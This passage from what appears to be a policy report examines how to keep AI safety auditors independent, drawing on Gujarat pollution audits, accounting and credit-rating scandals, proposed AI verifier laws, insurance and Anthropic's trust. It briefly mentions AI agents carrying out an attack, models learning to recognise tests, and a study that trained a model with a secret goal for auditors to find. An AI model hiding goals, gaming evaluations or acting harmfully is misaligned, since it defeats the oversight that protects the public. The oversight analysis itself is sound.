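About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, gives the difference as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

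The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same factories had been breaking the rules for years.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them remained above the limit. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

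Honest audits reduced pollution because the board was willing to punish the worst offenders. The White House accord has no penalties, so making its auditors more independent could improve their reports without changing what the companies do.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot show this directly, because every factory in the new system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. But Duflo and colleagues had some weaker evidence about individual parts.

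Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution at factories in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Something else could have changed at the same time, but reports under the old system showed no such jump.

Repeat measurements also seem to have helped. After a college checked a factory under the old system, that factory's auditor reported more accurately on other factories under that system, apparently because the auditor realised that anyone's work might be checked.

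The higher fee alone was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly. It was 21,000 rupees more than the average price under the old system, but honest measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor with no fear of being caught could have kept the extra money and continued to make up readings.

There is no separate evidence for random assignment or the central pool, but there are good reasons to think each depends on the other parts. If a pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses, the factory can shop around for a lenient one. If somebody else assigns the auditor but nobody checks the work, the factory can offer the auditor a bribe.

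The results therefore support the package as a whole, and give little reason to expect much from a pool of money alone.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the reform. The pollution board approved the changes in 2012, but needed the court's permission and did not introduce them until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. Repeating measurements at the factories had made it risky for auditors to lie, but 3ie reported that as of 2019 nobody was doing this, and officials were still reviewing the reports themselves.

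India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also require random assignment. They bar auditors from projects in which they have financial, professional or family ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. Even when an auditor is independent, the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit, and if the auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out.

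### Bias without dishonesty

An auditor who makes up a pollution reading knows it is false. AI evaluators are unlikely to do anything so crude, and critics who suggest that evaluators are on AI companies' payroll may be looking for the wrong kind of influence.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that most professionals do not notice the gradual build-up of pressure to favour a client, a process they called "moral seduction". An auditor who wants to keep a client might accept a doubtful explanation one year because it is not clearly wrong, then find it harder to reject the next year because they have already approved it. Each decision seems reasonable to the auditor, even if all of them favour the client.

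Experiments support the idea that people can believe their own biased judgements. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people connected to one side of a dispute leaned towards that side even in private assessments, despite a clear incentive to be objective. If they had only been trying to please their side, they would have had no reason to bias their private assessments.

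The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that their wish to keep good relations with AI companies had affected some of their decisions. Moore's research suggests that they may also have been biased in ways they did not notice. Hiring people of good character cannot fully solve this problem, and neither can asking them to disclose every influence on their judgement.

The Gujarat results offer some hope that better incentives can counteract the influence of personal ties, but the ties there were fairly shallow because an auditor spent only about three days a year at a factory. Evaluators who have desks at an AI company and eat lunch with its researchers may come to share the company's outlook even if they have no financial reason to please it.

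### Company accounts and credit ratings

American companies have long chosen and paid the auditors who check their accounts. By 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, was worried that auditors also earned a lot from consulting for the same clients, and it proposed to ban much of this work. The big accounting firms lobbied against the ban and increased their political donations, and the SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of service.

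The energy company Enron collapsed the following year after cutting its reported profits by $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from it in consulting fees. WorldCom, another Andersen client, later cut its reported profits by $9 billion. These cases are not a fair test of the disclosure rule, because much of the false accounting happened before the rule existed. But disclosure does not remove the auditor's incentives, and AEF-1, the main standard for AI evaluators, has the same weakness.

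The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an oversight board to inspect auditors and punish bad work, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. Moore and colleagues considered most of the act's rules on independence cosmetic. The lead partner on an audit had to change every five years, for example, but the accounting firm could stay indefinitely. The ban on other services didn't cover tax advice, and the board could grant exemptions.

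Three former chairmen of the SEC urged Congress to make companies change their audit firms regularly. The oversight board considered the idea again about a decade later. Moore and Bazerman (2012) complained in *How can we prevent another Enron or worse* that the investors who would benefit did not come to the board's hearings, while the affected industries worked with regulators to soften the rules. The board later dropped the idea.

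American accounting reform and Gujarat's reform each left out a part of the experiment that the other included. In the United States, inspectors check auditors' work, but companies choose their own auditors. Gujarat assigns auditors to companies but, at last report, had no repeat measurements to check their work.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had a similar conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued bonds usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-based investments that later lost most of their value.

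Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that payment influenced credit ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

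In 2008, New York's attorney general got the main credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their reviews in advance, so that they would be paid even if an issuer preferred another agency's rating. Issuers could still shop for ratings, but it cost them more. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to certain complex investments, which would have been much closer to the Gujarat system. The final law left the decision to the SEC, which studied the idea but did not adopt it.

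Both histories suggest that reformers find it easier to win new disclosures and inspections than to stop clients from choosing their own auditors. They don't prove that assigning auditors to clients would have prevented the scandals.

### Would random assignment work for AI?

The researchers in Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January that frontier safety evaluation probably had only a few hundred full-time staff, including between 21 and 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. A lottery might have only five suitable organisations to draw from, and perhaps three after excluding those with close ties to the developer.

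A lottery among three evaluators would still prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient one. But each evaluator would know that it was likely to be assigned the same developer again, and would still have reasons to stay on good terms. The developer could offer the evaluator's staff jobs or give the evaluator useful access for other research. Both concerns apply to METR even though it refuses payment from developers. A lottery also wouldn't correct for an outlook that all three evaluators shared.

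Researchers could compare hundreds of factories in Gujarat under two systems, but six AI developers are too few for a convincing experiment. An AI version of the reform would have to rely largely on evidence from other industries.

Secrecy makes frequent changes of auditor difficult. A new auditor has to learn how a developer's systems work before knowing what to ask for, and every change gives more people access to the developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. AI developers could check the security of every organisation in the pool in advance, then accept whichever one the lottery picked for the next three years.

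Assignment also works only if the developer cannot refuse it. Gujarat's factories could be closed for not filing an audit, yet about 30% of those in the study filed none in a typical year. For AI developers, the penalty would have to come from a contract.

### Checking a judgement that has no right answer

The repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. It works for waste water because two people who test the same water with the same equipment should get roughly the same answer, but competent and honest examiners may disagree about whether the same AI model is safe.

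A second team could still check some of an auditor's work this way. It could rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of the model, interview some of the same staff, or confirm that a safeguard was switched on when the auditor reported that it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors record their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Developers would also have to keep old versions of their models and give the second team access to them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not have repeated anything on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

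Paying for accuracy would be riskier. If no true value exists, the bonus would in practice reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checks them, so an auditor who noticed a danger everyone else had missed would lose money.

One alternative is to plant a problem and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, and Anthropic researchers have tried something similar with AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to investigate it without knowing what the goal was. Three teams found it. That exercise tested the teams' skill, but a surprise version during a real audit could also test auditors' honesty, because an auditor who kept quiet about a flaw could not be sure it wasn't planted. An outside body would have to plant the flaw, since the developer could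 warn an auditor it liked.

### Paying from a common pool

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of what they spend on buildings, chips and other capital for general-purpose AI. At the time, the leading companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so a contribution would be about

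$19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million

at the low end and $50 million at the high end. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from the industry and civil society groups. It would set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

Koivula and Tlaie point out that these sums are close to the average cost of a financial audit for a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that even a small levy could in some cases pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. It also lists other possible sources of funding, including regulators, insurers and businesses that use AI in sensitive work, but does not recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best.

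A voluntary fund would still depend on the companies. If one developer stopped paying after a bad report, the others could keep the fund going, which is an improvement on a contract between one developer and one auditor. But all the developers could leave together, or threaten to. Contributions paid several years in advance would reduce this risk, as Facebook's first grant to its Oversight Board did for a while. A compulsory levy would reduce it further. The board that inspects American accounting firms gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies, which cannot withhold payment over an inspection they dislike.

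Critics would also want to know who ran the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, should bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That would start the fund quickly, but if the same companies chose its directors, they would regain much of the influence that the pool was meant to remove. Gujarat's software offers a partial answer because it leaves officials no discretion over who audits whom. The directors of an AI fund would still decide who qualified for the lottery, so critics would need a say in the qualification rules. For example, they could ask for two draws, one among AI evaluators and one among accounting or security firms, so that no developer's audit depended entirely on people from the same small field.

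## Licensed private verifiers in American bills and laws

American lawmakers have mostly let AI developers choose their own auditors, whereas Gujarat took that choice away from factories. But several American bills and laws would limit developers to independent verification organisations (IVOs) that a government has approved. California and Connecticut have passed laws to approve IVOs, and two of the three main AI bills in Congress rely on them.

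### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the basic idea a "regulatory market". A government chooses an outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any regulator whose methods fail. Hadfield applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), written with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

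Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a voluntary version called "private governance". A developer that submits to a licensed body would get some protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

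Hadfield and Ball both believe that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. But their schemes give developers different reasons to want a verifier. A developer needs one to operate under Hadfield's scheme, while under Ball's it wants one because the certificate can save it money in court. A certificate from an undemanding verifier would offer the same legal protection for less trouble.

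### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. It would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also need an IVO to judge whether their frameworks were good enough.

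The IVO system in the July bill would work like this:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, writes the licensing rules.
2. An organisation applies with a plan that covers its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would get a developer to correct problems.
3. The Under Secretary grants a licence after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels can advise on the decision.
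4. Each very large developer hires a licensed IVO, at the latest a year after the first one is ready to take clients.
5. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

The last step is a clear improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI read several drafts before anyone else did. The IVO would also have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to describe any important limits on its access. The bill covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on.

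The bill's conflict-of-interest rules vary in strictness. An IVO must be independent of the whole industry, not only of its client, which could rule out a firm that audits one developer while selling another's products. Its subcontractors must meet the same standards, so an independent lead verifier could not pass the work to a specialist with a conflict of interest. For the yearly audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the bill leaves the Under Secretary to define an IVO's independence from the industry, which would be hard to do for an organisation whose clients are all AI developers.

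A lot therefore depends on one official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill let the Commerce Secretary alone appoint the Under Secretary, although the department's other under secretaries need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Confirmation would at least let critics question the candidate in public.

The standard that IVOs would apply is also less technical than it sounds. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Two competent verifiers could agree about what a model can do but reach opposite verdicts because one expects it to cure diseases and the other expects it mainly to improve advertising. Critics who object to METR's outlook would have at least as much reason to object to an IVO's.

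The July bill is stuck in committee. In late 2026 Trahan released a revised version, and on 4 December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with its two main rivals. The revised bill still relies on IVOs. It would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July bill, which would have displaced laws in California, New York and Illinois, it leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

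One of the rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, combines IVOs with a licence for the models themselves, so a developer would need government approval before releasing one. None of these bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Any that haven't will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to revive them.

### What the states have done

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. An early version would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. A later version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have set up a new state commission. The signed law has neither the commission nor the shield, which was the bill's main attraction for developers. AI Frontiers lists SB 813 as a bill that failed,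 which is true of the early version in the sense that its shield was dropped.

The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an IVO and when to suspend or remove one. Possible reasons for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but an IVO may take payment from a company it assesses if the fee is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result.

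The state has thus created the verifiers before creating much demand for them. A company's main incentive to be audited is that, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, as CIO Dive reported. Only registered auditors may sell or carry out AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

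By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, but the state has no licensing system like California's.

| Measure | Who does the checking | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs with a federal licence | Government could block dangerous models | Before Congress |
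| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Approval needed before release | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |
| California SB 813 | IVOs that a state agency designates | Voluntary, but an audit counts as evidence in court | Signed; takes effect 1 January |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five IVOs that the consumer protection department approves | A certificate helps in court without ruling out liability | Law |
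| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Yearly audit required | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | None yet | State commission is studying how to license IVOs |

None of these laws gives critics a right to object to a particular verifier. The federal bill's expert panels come closest, since they could advise the Under Secretary to refuse or withdraw a licence, but the July text does not specify who should sit on them. Congress could reserve some seats for consumer groups and safety campaigners, or let anyone file an objection before a licence is granted, as happens in many other kinds of licensing.

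### Government evaluators or an industry body

The SAFE AI Act would rely mostly on government evaluators rather than private verifiers. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

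Government evaluators have no clients to lose, so they lack the most obvious reason for leniency, but they can still be captured by the companies they evaluate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors working inside the banks who had become deferential to them. One interviewee had seen this begin within three weeks of starting the job. For the same reason, evaluators working inside AI companies would need to rotate regularly between companies.

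Some critics would also object to who employs the evaluators. They would presumably work for or alongside the government's AI evaluation centre. The White House had reportedly asked the centre's staff for informal reports, and people who fear government control of AI would see the SAFE AI Act as a much larger step towards it. The government would also have to hire from the same small pool as everyone else, probably at lower salaries.

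Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The July FRONTIER Act would hardly have been quicker, because it allowed 180 days for the rules and up to a year to hire a verifier. A developer could have waited about 18 months even if the first licence had been issued on the day the rules were ready.

In a July essay, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested a third arrangement, an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Those talks began before the September dispute.

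FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The brokers pay for it, and nearly all firms that deal with the public have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and has to approve most of its rules. Brokers cannot choose a more lenient alternative because there is only one FINRA. An AI body on this model would stop developers from choosing their own verifiers if membership was compulsory, but in the September talks it was apparently voluntary.

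The weakness of a single industry body is that everyone depends on its judgement and the industry helps to run it. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been a senior figure in FINRA's predecessor. In 2009, FINRA's review committee concluded that its examiners had failed to pursue facts about Madoff's firm that they should have pursued. It also found that FINRA had received credible warnings from several sources about Allen Stanford's huge fraud years before it collapsed. The examiners' legal powers did not cover everything that Madoff and Stanford did, so capture is not the only explanation. But a body that half a dozen AI companies founded and paid for would be suspected of capture from its first day, and critics would have no other body to turn to.

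Public members could reduce the problem. Most of FINRA's governors come from outside the industry, and Congress could require the same of an AI body. The founding companies should not choose those members themselves, the way Facebook did at first with its Oversight Board.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

The main argument against IVOs, made in AI Frontiers, is that a verifier could lose business by being strict, because developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act and the state schemes. Competition is supposed to improve verification methods, but it might also reward whichever licensed verifier asks for the fewest changes.

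The Gujarat results support the objection, although factories there differed from AI developers in many ways. Car exhaust tests in New York State provide more direct evidence about competition. The state licenses private garages to do the tests, and drivers can choose any of them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Licensing evidently did not stop garages from competing on leniency. The researchers thought this happened especially where firms could not compete on price, but AI verifiers could compete on price.

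The European Union's system for medical devices is closer still to the IVO model. National governments approve private "notified bodies", and each manufacturer chooses and pays one of them to certify its products. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's inspectors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. The case shows how little a licensed verifier may find if it makes only the checks its client expects. It does not prove that TÜV was lenient to keep a client, because the company was deliberately deceiving the inspectors. The EU afterwards introduced unannounced visits and made notified bodies requalify under stricter rules.

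Defenders of IVOs have several answers. Fathom emphasises that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

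This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too strong, since an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable danger in every report. Doctors who fear lawsuits similarly order unnecessary tests. The requirement to recommend a fix for each problem limits this a little, but a developer with 200 recommendations may have trouble telling which five are important.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely a lenient verifier is to be caught. A verifier that cared only about money would go easy on a client if

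*g* > *q* × *V*,

where *g* is the profit it keeps by doing so, *V* is what its licence is worth, and *q* is the added chance of losing the licence. Suppose a strict report would cost it a client worth $3 million a year, and its licence is worth $30 million. Then leniency pays unless it raises the chance of revocation by at least ten percentage points a year. If the only thing that could expose the verifier were a catastrophe, and leniency made one more likely by one percentage point, the expected cost would be just $300,000. So revocation will deter leniency about rare disasters only if someone checks the verifiers' work before a disaster happens. The Under Secretary would need staff who could repeat part of an assessment, and those staff would be hard to find.

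The number of verifiers creates another difficulty. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, the United States had only four accounting firms big enough to audit its largest companies. In 2005 prosecutors agreed not to take KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters if it met certain conditions, and many observers thought they feared reducing the number to three. An Under Secretary with three licensed IVOs might likewise hesitate to revoke a license, because developers are legally required to hire an IVO. With ten IVOs and only half a dozen very large developers, revoking a license would be easy, but most of the verifiers would have one client or none, and those with one would depend heavily on keeping it.

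Reputation is the next defence. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, notes that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as it did Andersen. But Andersen had an excellent reputation to lose and still approved Enron's accounts. Reputation also works best when the people relying on a certificate can refuse one from a firm they don't respect. Large business customers and investors might do that, but someone whose computer is attacked by an escaped model would have had no chance to.

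The arguments about expertise and flexibility are stronger. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that most people who understand frontier safety now work for the companies, and that a legal requirement for verification would create a profession outside them. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and he and Hadfield are defending a scheme they helped to design. But steady demand probably would attract people, since a graduate choosing a career today can't be sure that AI evaluation will exist as a job in five years.

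King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. An IVO could drop a test as soon as models learned to recognise it, whereas an agency might need a year to change its rules. But developers would not all face the same test. Freedman and Hadfield complain that the public cannot tell whether companies evaluate risks consistently. That problem would remain if six developers hired four verifiers with competing methods. The bill's minimum requirements for assessments would help if they were specific enough for outsiders to compare two reports.

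OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, which Rubio-Licht also mentioned, will not reassure people who expect IVOs to be lenient. But it doesn't prove they would be, since a company may prefer one federal system to an unpredictable mix of state laws. Some in the industry disliked an earlier draft of the bill because they thought it was too strict, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

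Congress could have the Under Secretary assign a verifier to each developer for a few years at a time, instead of letting developers choose. The government would still license several verifiers, each with its own methods. This would keep most of what defenders value and drop the feature that critics attack. Verifiers could compete for licences and on the quality of their work, but would no longer compete for developers' approval.

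### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judges a model safe has to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier that makes the same mistake has already collected its fee. The insurer therefore has a reason to examine the developer carefully, charge more for dangerous practices, and refuse cover until the developer fixes the worst of them.

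Insurance has sometimes worked this way. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sold cover for industrial boilers together with regular inspections, because finding a cracked boiler before it exploded saved the company money. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn the causes, but the AI catastrophes that people worry about have not happened, so insurers would have almost no history on which to base a price. Freedman and Hadfield argue that independent verification has to come first, since insurers have no trusted source of information on these risks. In that case insurance would complement IVOs, and insurers could hire them.

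The more basic problem is that an insurer cares only about losses it will have to pay. Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $5 billion of cover, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. The public would save an average of

$200 billion × 0.0005 = $100 million a year,

so the safeguard is well worth having. The insurer would save

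$5 billion × 0.0005 = $2.5 million a year,

and would not insist on it. Raising the required cover would help, but an insurer can promise to pay only what it has, and one accident might hit several insured companies at once. Nobody can insure against the worst outcome that some critics fear, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Insurers also pay only when the law makes their customer liable. If a court found a developer not liable for what its agents did, the insurer would owe nothing, however great the damage. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and compulsory insurance would need a rule like that to do much good. To deal with uninsurable losses, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts be allowed to award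 extra damages for a smaller accident if it came close to being a much larger one. Insurers would then have to consider disasters too big to insure, though a jury would have to estimate how close the accident came.

Nuclear power is an example of how governments handle risks too large for private insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must buy as much private insurance as the market will provide, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. The law caps their liability at that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any further damages.

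The shared layer of insurance gives every nuclear plant owner a financial interest in its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams often include experienced staff on loan from other plants, and the institute's ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it had made the industry considerably safer.

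Elon Musk's plan for rival AI companies to test one another's models lacks this incentive. If OpenAI, Google and xAI each had to help pay for an accident at any of the others, they could lose money by going easy on a rival, and they would gain more from getting its faults fixed than from exaggerating them. But the companies would still be checking one another in private. The institute keeps its plant reports confidential, and an AI version that did the same would do little to reassure critics who distrust the whole industry.

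### Harms and people outside the assessment

Better incentives would make verifiers more careful about the questions the law requires them to ask. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

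The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged a hundred people to kill themselves in separate conversations, or a model that unfairly turned down a million job applications. An IVO could therefore give a developer an excellent report without looking at either problem.

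CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools used in hiring. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Employers also decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on only 18. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covered, but outsiders could not tell them apart from those that were ignoring the law.

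A certificate can do harm if it helps a company in court. California and Connecticut both let a developer use verification as evidence in its defence, which is reasonable if the verifier looked at the kind of harm in question. Otherwise, a parent suing over a chatbot's advice to a child might find the company defending itself with a certificate about biological weapons. Judges could exclude such irrelevant evidence, but they would find it harder to exclude a general assessment that mentioned child safety in one paragraph.

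California's law at least allows IVOs to examine any risk that an AI system poses. Whether they do will depend on the criteria that the state agency writes by 2028. The agency's working groups for this process must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations, among others, "as appropriate".

Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI governance lab and co-wrote its warning, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless someone also tells the people affected when a model fails and the company is obliged to fix it. Employees who know what a verifier missed would be another safeguard, but the July FRONTIER Act offered them little. It let anyone report a serious incident in confidence but left out an earlier draft's protection for workers who did, an omission that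 *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises.

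## Safety trustees and board members at Anthropic and OpenAI

A licensed verifier could tell the government that a developer is careless, but it would lack the directors' power to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some of that power to people whose job is to weigh safety against profit: the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the directors of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI.

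### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. It owns one special share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have little reason to put outsiders' interests first. The trust therefore makes most of the board answerable to people who do not profit from the company. Noah Feldman, whose memo led to Facebook's Oversight Board, helped test the design.

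Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviews. They were

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute;
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action;
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI;
- Zach Robinson, head of Effective Ventures US, one of the main organisations in effective altruism.

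Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January, Anthropic (2026) added that trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". The company's role could range from being told of a choice as a courtesy to having something close to a veto.

Of the original five trustees, only Shah was still serving in October 2026. The other three trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

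Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic to get the job. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has the same conflict of interest as an evaluator who might. A rule against hiring trustees until a few years after they step down would put very little burden on Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees made their name in AI safety, whereas Christiano did. People who think AI companies are reckless would count this against the trust. People who think the risks are exaggerated, or who distrust effective altruism, might find Bernanke and Fontaine easier to accept than the original five. The trust has nobody from a consumer, labour or civil rights group to represent critics concerned with present harms.

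The trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of directors. One appointee resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still vacant in early October, which left three trust appointees, two founders and an investors' representative. If the board ties, the chief executive has the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest. For at least four months, the trust's directors could therefore have lost any contested vote, and the trustees could have restored the majority by appointing one person.

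### Who can overrule the trustees

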